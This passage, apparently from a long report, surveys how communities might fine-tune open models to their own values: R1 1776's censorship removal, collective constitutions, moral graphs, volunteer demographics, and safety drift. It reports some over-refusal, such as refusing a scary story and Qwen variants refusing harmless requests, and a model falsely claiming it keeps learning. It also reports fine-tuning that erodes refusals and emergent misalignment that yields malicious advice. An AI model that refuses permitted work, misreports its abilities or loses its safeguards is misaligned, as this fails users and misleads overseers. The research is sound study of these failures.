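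The size of these gains is uncertain. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, so the models may have partly learned its quirks. Zhang and colleagues defend the design by arguing that any errors by the judge affect all three kinds of dataset. That supports comparisons across a row of the table, but not the exact percentages. Win rates also show which way a model moved but not how far. A model that preached in every answer would beat the original on traditional values nearly every time, even though few religious users would want it.

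Some training runs failed. When the researchers did too little to keep the model close to its starting point, reinforcement learning on the 21 models' short answers produced models that replied "no" to almost everything. One DPO run produced a model that ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. The researchers had to tune the settings for each combination of model, value and dataset. DPO on the larger Llama used 32 data-centre processors for up to four hours. A volunteer group could rent those for one run but might struggle to afford dozens of trials.

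A group can use existing preference data instead of collecting its own. The public Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built with the new sampling method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries as their survey, while PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons by 1,500 people. Two-thirds of the Community Alignment comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices in their own words for 44% of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a project can see where opinions differ. The dataset keeps each person's choices separate, so a community could also train on the choices of the annotators who most resemble its members.

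The annotators earned $28–90 an hour, which few volunteer projects could afford. The training experiments used PRISM's prompts and an AI annotator, so they support Zhang and colleagues' method of generating answers for the dataset, but they don't test how well a model trained on the human choices would serve the people who made those choices.

### R1 1776 and the limits of retraining in one language

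The best-known attempt to change a released model's politics came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. A 2026 study of 145 politically sensitive questions, cited by the Asia research institute CEIAS, found that Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the time and Western models at most 3%. Perplexity wanted to use R1, but its team wrote in a blog post quoted by eWeek that it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

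Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, wrote or gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained R1 on this material. It published the retrained model in February 2025 as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, describes a test in which human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers across more than 1,000 multilingual examples. The company presents the model as fully "uncensored", unbiased and accurate.

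In an outside test, R1 1776 censored none of 10,030 English questions that R1 had censored. Naseh and colleagues had collected these questions, which other companies' models did not treat as harmful. R1 had answered 97% of them with stock praise of China or its policies and refused the rest.

The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and propaganda, tried Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 in March 2025. It found more nuance on most contentious topics in English, but the answers in Chinese were "largely unaltered". When asked in Chinese about Taiwan, the model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China since ancient times. When asked about human rights in Xinjiang, it praised the government and dismissed foreign criticism as ideological. The article quotes a few answers and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

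A developer who posts as xlr8harder got a similar result with 50 requests, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese. The developer suggested that this was a "generalization failure", meaning that what a model learns in one language does not fully carry over to another. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English.

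Pretraining may be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data and showed that it can influence how models answer questions about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, which their American developers presumably didn't intend. If much of the Chinese text a model is trained on takes the state's view, 40,000 prompts in several languages have to counteract a large amount of data.

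DeepSeek probably added much of R1's English censorship late in training. V3, a general-purpose model that the company used in training R1, censored only 13% of Naseh and colleagues' questions. This overstates the difference between the models, because the researchers had picked questions that R1 censored. Later fine-tuning may be better at reversing earlier fine-tuning than at reversing what a model learned from trillions of tokens, but no one has tested this directly on R1 1776.

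Even a successful correction may not survive compression of the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted censorship, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Many people who run models at home use compressed copies, so a project should test those as well as the version it trained.

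Removing a model's refusals is a smaller change than shifting its stance. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a China Media Project report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describes altered copies of DeepSeek's models whose makers had removed the refusals, believing this would remove the Chinese state's influence. The copies did answer, but they still selected and framed information much as official Chinese sources do.

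### Regional models on borrowed foundations

Companies and governments outside the United States and China have their own reasons to retrain models. Singapore's digital minister has complained that Western models, which learn mainly from English text, may not meet the needs of South-East Asia. Few of these projects can pay for pretraining, and many start from a Chinese model because it is free, capable and good at many languages. According to Colville and colleagues, 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

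NurAI, from the Malaysian company Zetrix, is the most openly value-driven of the regional models in the report. Zetrix calls it the first "Shariah-aligned" language model and offers it to Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia as an alternative to Western and Chinese systems. The company built it on DeepSeek's V3, with help from DeepSeek's staff, and drew on the work of Islamic scholars across South-East Asia. It answers in Arabic, Malay, Indonesian and English, and users can set their location to get advice suited to it.

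A survey like the one Zhang and colleagues ran in five countries could test whether NurAI's answers suit those users better than V3's would. Colville and colleagues looked instead for signs of Chinese state messaging. They tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models that others had built on them, and found some in all ten. Their method was qualitative, with about three attempts at each question, so it can detect a leaning but can't measure its strength.

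Their tests also suggest that a skew is not always strongest in its home language. When they asked in English, Qwen 3 firmly defended the Chinese government's conduct in Xinjiang, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The older Qwen 2.5 listed criticisms of China's international reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese, but not in Thai or Hindi.

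The clearest case of an inherited stance comes from Japan. Abeja, a listed company backed by Google, Nvidia and a government grant of 100 million yen, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to work better in Japanese. It wanted a small, accurate model for factories and offices, and Colville and colleagues mention no attempt to change the model's political stance. When asked about Xinjiang in Japanese, the model sometimes answered in Chinese. It listed the allegations of abuse alongside Beijing's denials, and one answer described the model as a product of Alibaba Cloud, inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

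The model's answer about the islands that Japan controls and China claims depended on which names the prompt used. When the prompt used only the Japanese name, Senkaku, the answer acknowledged that Japan controlled the islands. When the prompt also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer described them as Chinese territory since ancient times. Japanese testers who used only the name familiar to them would not have seen the problem.

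## How a group agrees on rules for a model

Fine-tuning moves a model towards values somebody has already chosen. Perplexity's staff chose them for R1 1776, and Zetrix drew on Islamic scholars for NurAI. A community has to choose its values together and then put its decision into a form a training program can use.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest record of a group agreeing on rules for a model. It describes an experiment by CIP and Anthropic in which about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot in 2023, and Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the winning ones. As far as Huang and colleagues know, nobody had done this before. The model is long out of date, and professional researchers ran the experiment, but a volunteer project would have to go through much the same steps.

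### From a thousand people to 275 statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. Earlier pilots had drawn a lot of spam, so the researchers invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. The sample therefore probably leaned towards people with an interest in technology. The researchers assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but having heard of a product is a much easier criterion to meet than having talked about it in the past month.

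Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could add their own statements after voting on at least 30. People in the pilots had been unsure what to propose, so the researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them modelled on principles Anthropic already used. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

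Only 275 statements passed moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity. They reworded some statements instead of deleting them. Much of this was probably uncontroversial, but a handful of people discarded about three-quarters of what the public had written.

### Group-aware consensus

If a simple majority decided which statements became principles, the largest faction could write them all. Huang and colleagues instead ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. Polis finds the groups from the votes alone. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. There were two clusters in this case, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These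 add up to 1,094, and the paper does not explain why that exceeds the 1,002 participants.)

The score for a statement s is

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree" on s. A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that in at least one group nobody does. To become a principle, a statement needed about 0.723. These three made-up statements use the real group sizes.

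| Statement | Group A (708) | Group B (386) | Everyone | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put free speech before politeness | 90% | 50% | 76% | 0.45 | Fails |
| Avoid politics unless asked | 96% | 70% | 87% | 0.67 | Fails |
| Keep answers short | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Passes |

Three-quarters of all participants support the first statement, but just half of group B supports it, so the product of the two groups' support rates is only 0.45 (0.90 × 0.50). The second statement has slightly more overall support than the third but still fails because its support is uneven between the groups.

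With two groups, a cut-off of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous. The same cut-off becomes much stricter as the number of groups grows. If five groups each agree at 85%, the score is only 0.44, and to reach 0.723 each would need about 94%. A varied community that adopted this cut-off unchanged could end up with very few rules.

The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing list of principles, not because they thought it was the right amount of agreement. That list contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. Keeping the lists similar made the two models easier to compare and training less likely to go wrong. The median statement scored 0.70, so slightly fewer than half were included.

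One statement put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus. When participants disagree like this, the method leaves out both sides, and the model gets no instruction on the point. Any faction big enough to form its own cluster can block a statement this way, although it can't pass one alone. The people who write the opening statements, moderate the submissions and set the cut-off have more influence than any voter, so insiders who wanted to take over would seek those jobs.

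### From statements to a trained model

Three researchers merged overlapping statements by hand and rewrote each as an instruction for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles and shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's constitution. It put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

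Anthropic then applied Constitutional AI, a form of preference optimization in which a language model, instead of a person, picks the better of two answers by checking them against the written principles. A short list of sentences can therefore replace a lot of human labelling. As with any preference data, the answers still have to differ in ways that matter under the principles. Huang and colleagues concede that they used the same harmful prompts with both constitutions and might have done better with prompts chosen to suit the public's principles.

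They trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The clearest difference was in stereotyping. A test called BBQ presents a short text and asks a question that the text gives too little information to answer, such as which of two people, one old and one young, struggles with computers. It measures how far the answers follow the stereotype. The public model had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, and the difference was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentions explicitly.

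By contrast, OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions described earlier, showed no measurable change in which political groups the model resembled more and which less. But the public model resembled every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less than the other model did. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, which makes a model's answers look less like a person's.

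Public input therefore reduced one kind of skew and left another in place, perhaps because of the selection rule. People who disagree about politics can still agree that an AI should be impartial and should treat disabled people well, so principles like these pass easily. A principle that would move the model towards one side's view of taxes or abortion would need support from about 85% of both opinion groups. Because the process screens out politically divisive principles, it is unlikely to help a community much in correcting a political skew.

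Raters also compared the models for safety. The scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means one model wins about 53% of comparisons. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it is unclear which model was rated safer, because the same scores are labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its results table.

The researchers could not directly measure how well a model followed its constitution, but their sample conversations suggest that the public model applied some principles too literally. One principle favours the response that is "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model apologised and refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles told one. Few people who voted for an AI that isn't scary are likely to have wanted it to refuse such requests. Another principle favours responses that show "learning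 from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said that its training never stopped. The other model said, more accurately, that it does not learn from new experience.

### Constitutions that nobody used

CIP later used the same voting method with the three communities in its Community Models trials. According to CIP, their constitutions were much more specific than the American one. The Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that worked in Sinhala, Tamil and English, explained technical ideas with local examples and followed Sri Lankan data protection law. The Nigerian influencers wanted warnings about privacy, misinformation and religious offence, and suggestions that put local solutions before outside help. The former prisoners wanted a safe place to ask questions, because therapists employed by a parole department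 can pass on what they hear to parole agents.

Besides the ease of prompting an ordinary chatbot, CIP gives two reasons why members seldom used the models they had written rules for. First, people easily agree that an AI should "be fair" but find it much harder to say where current models fall short, so a constitution can win wide support without fixing any problem its writers had noticed. Second, most people use AI alone, and even if they like the idea of a model shaped by the whole group, they turn to ChatGPT when they have a question because it is quicker.

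CIP suggests starting from failures instead of principles. A group would first collect prompts that existing models handle badly, then write rules for those cases and compare the old and new answers. Volunteers who can't find ten bad answers would also learn early that they probably don't need their own model.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the problem starts with asking people for short statements. They criticize Collective Constitutional AI for mixing up values, policies and vague hopes. One of the "shared values" they quote as evidence, that the AI should not give advice, is in fact on Huang and colleagues' list of statements rejected for low agreement. But their criticism is fair, because the final constitution includes instructions to prefer the response with "the most good qualities" and,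 elsewhere, the one that is "most acceptable".

Their alternative is the moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. They built one with 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant chose one of three hard requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a pregnancy she is thinking of ending, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.
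2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about similar choices in their own life and what they had paid attention to. It condensed the answers into a "values card". Someone who began with a slogan about abortion might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether that person had become wiser.
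4. When a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the kind of situation.
5. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, followed the arrows to find the top values for each situation.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier description of the method by its developer, the Meaning Alignment Institute, explains the last step with three people. Alice considers Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice trusts Betty's judgement here, it seems reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. But Alice's vote may then support a value she has never read. The institute accepts that wisdom and democratic legitimacy may conflict here, and proposes a setting to limit how far a vote can travel along the arrows.

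The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, and half the participants finished within 15 minutes. About 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. In the abortion case, women with experience of the decision most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had named these women as experts. When the researchers counted direct votes instead, it slipped slightly.

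This is a better way to get detail out of people than a list of slogans, but the agreement it produces is open to doubt. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change of mind would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they have not measured by how much. They also found that participants endorsed cards written for a different request about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). They take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are so easy to agree with that people would endorse them in any situation.

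An arrow also needs only a majority, so a minority opinion group has none of the protection that group-aware consensus gives it. The institute says its method suits problems with an answer everyone can accept, and that nobody should use it to decide who wins and who loses. Many disputes over a shared model will have winners and losers. The 2024 paper also builds the graph but leaves model training to later work, so it cannot show whether people would like the result.

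### Supplying data instead of rules

A group can skip the rules and write training material directly. In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?* (2026), Dal Molin and Rowe built a dataset with 65 participants and used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 people then talked to the new model and judged it for gender bias. They offer this as a proof of concept for fine-tuning based on care and consent, which they call "repair". Their project is close to what a volunteer group could manage, because the model is small enough to adapt on ordinary equipment and the data came from dozens of people. Having different people write the data and judge the result was sensible, but 19 judges can detect only fairly large changes.

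A more ambitious idea is to have communities write stories. Developers have found that training a model on stories about an AI assistant acting well, before the usual fine-tuning, can improve its behaviour, though results with the most advanced models are mixed. So far, other models have written most of these stories. Under a 2026 proposal, members of the public would write them instead, describing how an assistant ought to treat a grieving neighbour or a customer in a market. Stories can include detail that a one-line principle leaves out, and people can contribute them without holding a vote.

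The lack of a vote is also a weakness. If some people write stories that praise an assistant for mentioning God to the bereaved, and others write stories that praise it for keeping religion out, the model trains on both, and the balance depends on which side wrote more. The community never settles the disagreement, so there is no decision for anyone to look up.

### Who takes part

Whichever method a group uses, the outcome depends on who takes part. The constitution and the moral graph both came from samples that researchers had recruited to resemble the US population, but a community project usually has to work with whoever volunteers.

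OpenAssistant, a project to create open training data for chatbots, relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 of them wrote messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked one another's replies. When their rankings differed, the project used a voting rule to merge them into one. A single ranking is convenient for training, but it doesn't show where a minority's preferences differed.

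The project surveyed its contributors through an announcement on Discord, the chat service many of them used. Of the 270 who replied, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The real proportions could be quite different, because only about 2% of the volunteers replied and, as Kilcher and colleagues warn, active members were more likely to see the survey and answer it.

A small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant share of the messages, which probably gives their values and interests extra weight in the data. Spanish and English were the two dominant languages, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. Publicity from a few popular people can therefore unintentionally change the make-up of a volunteer dataset.

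Wikipedia's experience suggests that such imbalances do not go away with time. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of editors in the latest worldwide survey were men and 14% were women, although women make up nearly half of the encyclopedia's readers. In the United States, women's share is 16–18% and has not changed significantly in recent years. Surveys of volunteers can undercount women, and when Hill and Shaw corrected an older Wikipedia survey for this, women's share rose from 12.7% to 16.1%. Wikipedia had aimed for 25%, but co-founder Jimmy Wales said in 2015 that it had missed the target.

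Recruitment makes a big difference to who takes part. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings new editors to Wikipedia, reports that 58% of participants in its 2024 programmes were women. They followed the same rules as other Wikipedia editors, but they had been invited to join.

Some evidence suggests that the make-up of a group affects the resulting model, though a gender gap need not produce a value skew, since men and women may want much the same from a chatbot. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned models on the ratings of different social groups. The choice of group shifted the models' scores by 5.0 percentage points for political leaning, 4.7 for race and 3.4 for gender. These effects are modest, but a project with nine men to every woman, or hardly any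 religious members, would introduce them from the start.

Group-aware consensus does little to correct this, because it protects only minorities that are large enough for Polis to identify as a group. Suppose that 20 devout believers join a project and Polis places them in a cluster of 700 mostly secular volunteers. If all 20 reject a statement that everyone else likes, agreement in their cluster falls from 100% to about 97%, and the statement still passes easily. Believers who never joined have no effect on the result.

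How much this matters depends on who the model is for. If OpenAssistant's volunteers had wanted a chatbot only for themselves, their views would have been the right target, whatever their age or sex. The former prisoners in CIP's trial were in that position. A project that offers its variant to the general public needs to recruit people unlike its volunteers, or at least compare the finished model with those people's views.

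## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety behaviour

A group that trains a model on its own values may unintentionally change how the model answers dangerous requests. Developers train chatbots to refuse to help with poisoning, fraud and the like, and these refusals depend on the same weights that a community adjusts to get warmer answers about grief. Safety drift is the loss of a model's safeguards as a side effect of later training. Some people remove safeguards on purpose, but the makers of a drifted variant usually don't know that it has lost them.

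In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on the Alpaca dataset and the similar Dolly dataset, and both models gave more harmful responses than before. Later teams got similar results with other models and data, including school mathematics problems, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

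### How harmless training weakens refusals

Newer models have the same weakness, to widely varying degrees. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four small assistants from Meta, Google and Alibaba on up to five kinds of harmless data. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and data and stayed level in the other. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on Dolly's broad mix of questions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code barely affected a Qwen model but cut a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 78% to 14%.

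In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. They found one pattern of activity that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separated compliant answers from refusals. The two patterns were almost unrelated in the middle layers, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the model's activity still differed between harmful and harmless prompts, but its activity on harmful prompts had moved well towards compliance. Training on thousands of examples in which every request gets a helpful answer had apparently made the model more inclined to answer requests in general.

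*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another, carry signals both for refusing and for making things up. Fine-tuning dampens these heads because that makes the model better at its new task, but this also weakens refusals. The two accounts are compatible, since neither requires the model to lose its ability to recognise harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also cites evidence that information about harm can survive in a model that gives harmful answers.

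It is less clear which harmless data does the most damage. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the most damage to open-ended questions with long answers, which fits the poor results from Dolly. An earlier study that Fraser and colleagues cite attributed it to lists and mathematical formats, which is hard to reconcile with the small losses from mathematics. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk depends on whether training replaces refusals with answers, as well as on whether the content is harmful.

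### Two medical variants of one model

Published variants differ just as much. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical requests. These included requests about covert poisoning and lethal overdoses, and about 40% were disguised as professional or forensic questions. An AI judge marked an answer unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, and actionable if it gave concrete steps someone could follow. In a sample of 200 answers, the judge and human reviewers agreed 91% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe.

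Six of the models the team tested come from Llama 3.1 8B. One is Meta's own assistant, Instruct, and three of the others are built on it.

| Model | Starting point | Unsafe answers | Actionable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | – | 59.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Pretrained model | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| FuseChat (general conversation) | Instruct | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Medical-Finetuned | Instruct | 4.8% | 4.0% |
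| UltraMedical | Instruct | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Aloe-Beta (medical, with safety examples) | Pretrained model | 23.9% | 19.4% |

UltraMedical and Medical-Finetuned were both made by fine-tuning the same assistant, Instruct, to know more medicine. UltraMedical became about as unsafe as the pretrained model was before Meta's safety training, while Medical-Finetuned became less safe by three percentage points. In the worst category, anaesthesia for illegal organ removal, UltraMedical gave unsafe answers 92.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% for Instruct.

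Medical training therefore doesn't have to cause this loss. The result depends on how the training is done, but Li, Sun and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't tell which choice mattered. They suspect the training objective, and note that UltraMedical was trained on medical text without explicit safety constraints. Aloe-Beta's makers did include safety examples, which probably helps explain why it is much safer than the pretrained model it came from. But it still gave unsafe answers about 15 times as often as Instruct. A small team that starts from a pretrained model has to replace all of Meta's safety work, which it would only have to preserve if it started from a finished assistant.

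Fraser and colleagues tested one such choice, the source of the answers, in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the datasets' own answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers did far less damage, which suggests that the harm comes from unfamiliar content or style and not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. But if a community trains a model on answers the model would usually give, the model's values won't change much either. A possible compromise is to have the upstream model write varied answers and let community members choose among them, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did in their experiments on diverse values. Those answers would be in the model's own style, but whether that would protect its refusals is untested.

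### An audit of published small variants

The experiments above mostly use a few standard datasets, so they may not represent the fine-tuned models people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited 14 models from two popular families on Hugging Face, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with 12,538 prompts from 15 public tests. They scored each model on resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning.

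Six of seven fine-tuned Llama variants scored 1 to 14 points lower on safety than Meta's assistant, and one scored 6 points higher. The paper reports an average loss of 4.9 points, but this counts the raw pretrained model as a fine-tuned variant. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points. Excluding it also reduces the average loss on cyberattacks from 4.8 points to 0.6. That average is small because large gains in two variants nearly cancel out a 30-point loss in another. The seven variants lost more in general knowledge and reasoning, about 9 points on average, than in safety.

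The Qwen variants showed no average loss of safety. Their main fault was the opposite one of refusing too many harmless requests.

This is a milder picture than the experiments give, but it comes from a hand-picked sample. Han and Takahashi started from about 2,700 variants and favoured those with good documentation, but deliberately included a few that their makers had made unsafe. Undocumented variants could be better or worse. The spread matters more to a community than the average, because it will publish one variant and needs to know how that one behaves.

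### Unstable safety scores

One test isn't enough to show how fine-tuning affects a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training. They saved 150 versions in total and gave each the same 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but by differing amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. If volunteers train two variants once each and keep the one with the better safety score, that score may be better only by chance.

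The choice of test can matter more than the seed. In tests by Seth and colleagues, one medically tuned Llama model refused 80% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 22% in another. Some compliance is also less serious than it looks. One model that Fraser and colleagues tested answered a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless text. Fine-tuned models also sometimes produce incoherent answers, and a broken model may appear safe simply because it can't explain anything. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that safety judgements of incoherent answers are unreliable.

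General tests can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular use. Seth and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general tests fell by only 4 percentage points. But when testers pushed it to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 96% of its responses justified decisions by protected characteristics such as sex or religion. A religious community would have to write its own test to find out whether its variant had a similar problem.

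### Emergent misalignment

In the cases so far, the model complies with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), models trained this way gave malicious advice about entirely different topics. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to fine-tuning that erodes the internal structures on which a model's good behaviour depends.

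Few communities would train a model on insecure code, but they might well use their own forum archives, which can contain a good deal of spite or bad advice alongside the culture that members want to capture. Nobody has shown that ordinary forum posts cause emergent misalignment, but the insecure-code finding is a good reason to read the data before training. It also means that a variant needs testing on subjects beyond those it was trained for.

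### Whether training on values has the same effect

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports the most direct test, in which models were trained to express chosen values and then examined for other changes. Training a model on even positive or neutral values could make it less safe or lead it to present itself as more human. The size of this effect for a real community is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have trained a model on a group's agreed values and compared its answers to dangerous requests before and after.

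There are two reasons to expect at least some drift. First, questions about grief, marriage or politics are open-ended and tend to get long answers, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found this kind of data the most damaging. Second, value training often aims to get answers to questions that the original model avoids. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), some models gave no usable answer to a share of survey questions about values, probably because their safety training discouraged them from taking sides on controversial issues. Fine-tuning on the survey answers of particular social groups largely removed these refusals. This served the researchers' purpose, but Wang and colleagues consider replacing refusals with answers risky. The 2026 study did not test whether the models also became more likely to answer harmful requests.

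The model trained on the American public's constitution was about as safe as its counterpart, but this is only limited reassurance because Anthropic used harmful prompts in training both. The comparison can't show what would have happened without them.

Other research measures harms closer to a community's own concerns. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that training on culturally aligned preferences cut culturally harmful answers, such as ones repeating stereotypes about an ethnic group, from 72% to 3% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. A model could improve this much on stereotypes and still become more willing to explain how to poison someone, because the tests for these two harms use different questions.

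Correcting a skew for some people can create one for others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models to match the five demographic groups that each had served worst, then checking 58 other groups. On average, the other groups saw no statistically significant change. But the five groups that Bielik, a Polish language model, served worst were all American before the training and all elderly Chinese afterwards. For one of these elderly Chinese groups, the distance between the model's answers and the group's own more than tripled. Volunteers who check only whether their own members are satisfied would miss this.

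### Screening the data and constraining the training

The simplest remedy is to remove the most damaging examples before training, but ordinary toxicity filters miss them because nothing in them is toxic. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues estimate how far each example would push the model towards complying with harmful requests, then drop the worst 20%. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 11% to 62% after training on unscreened Alpaca, but only to 33% after training on the screened version. Screening Dolly helped Llama 3 less. Its rate rose from 13% to 79% without screening and to 60% with it. Training Llama 3 on only the 1,000 safest examples from either dataset lowered its rate from 13% to about 2%. But the safest examples may not be the ones that teach a model a community's values.

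A stricter approach limits what training can change. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, first run the original model on harmful prompts that it refuses and record the numbers that enter each layer. If X stands for those numbers, W for the layer's weights and ΔW for the change that fine-tuning makes, they require that

(W + ΔW)X ≈ WX

so that the layer goes on treating those prompts as it did before. Training remains free to change how the layer handles everything else. This alone is not enough, because changes in earlier layers can alter the numbers that arrive. A second constraint therefore penalises shifts in the internal features associated with refusing:

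total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on three tasks: sorting film reviews, sorting news stories and solving mathematics problems. It gave harmful answers to 66% of malicious prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and to 10% after the constrained version. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 87%, while the rival method that did best on safety cut it to 74%. All three tasks are narrower than learning a community's values. The method also needs an extra model to identify the features, trained on about 100 million tokens, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computing power. But one research group could train the extra model and share it with everyone who uses the same upstream model.

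The people who choose the harmful prompts also decide which refusals the model keeps. If DeepSeek had written the list of harmful prompts for R1, it could have included questions about Taiwan. A community would need to choose its own list, or at least read the one it borrows.

### Repairing a finished variant

Many volunteers will discover drift only after training, or in a variant that someone else made. Seth and colleagues compared three ways to deal with it. The quickest is a patch. It takes the difference between a safety-trained reference model and the model that the reference came from, and adds some multiple α of that difference to the drifted weights:

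repaired weights = drifted weights + α × (reference weights − base weights)

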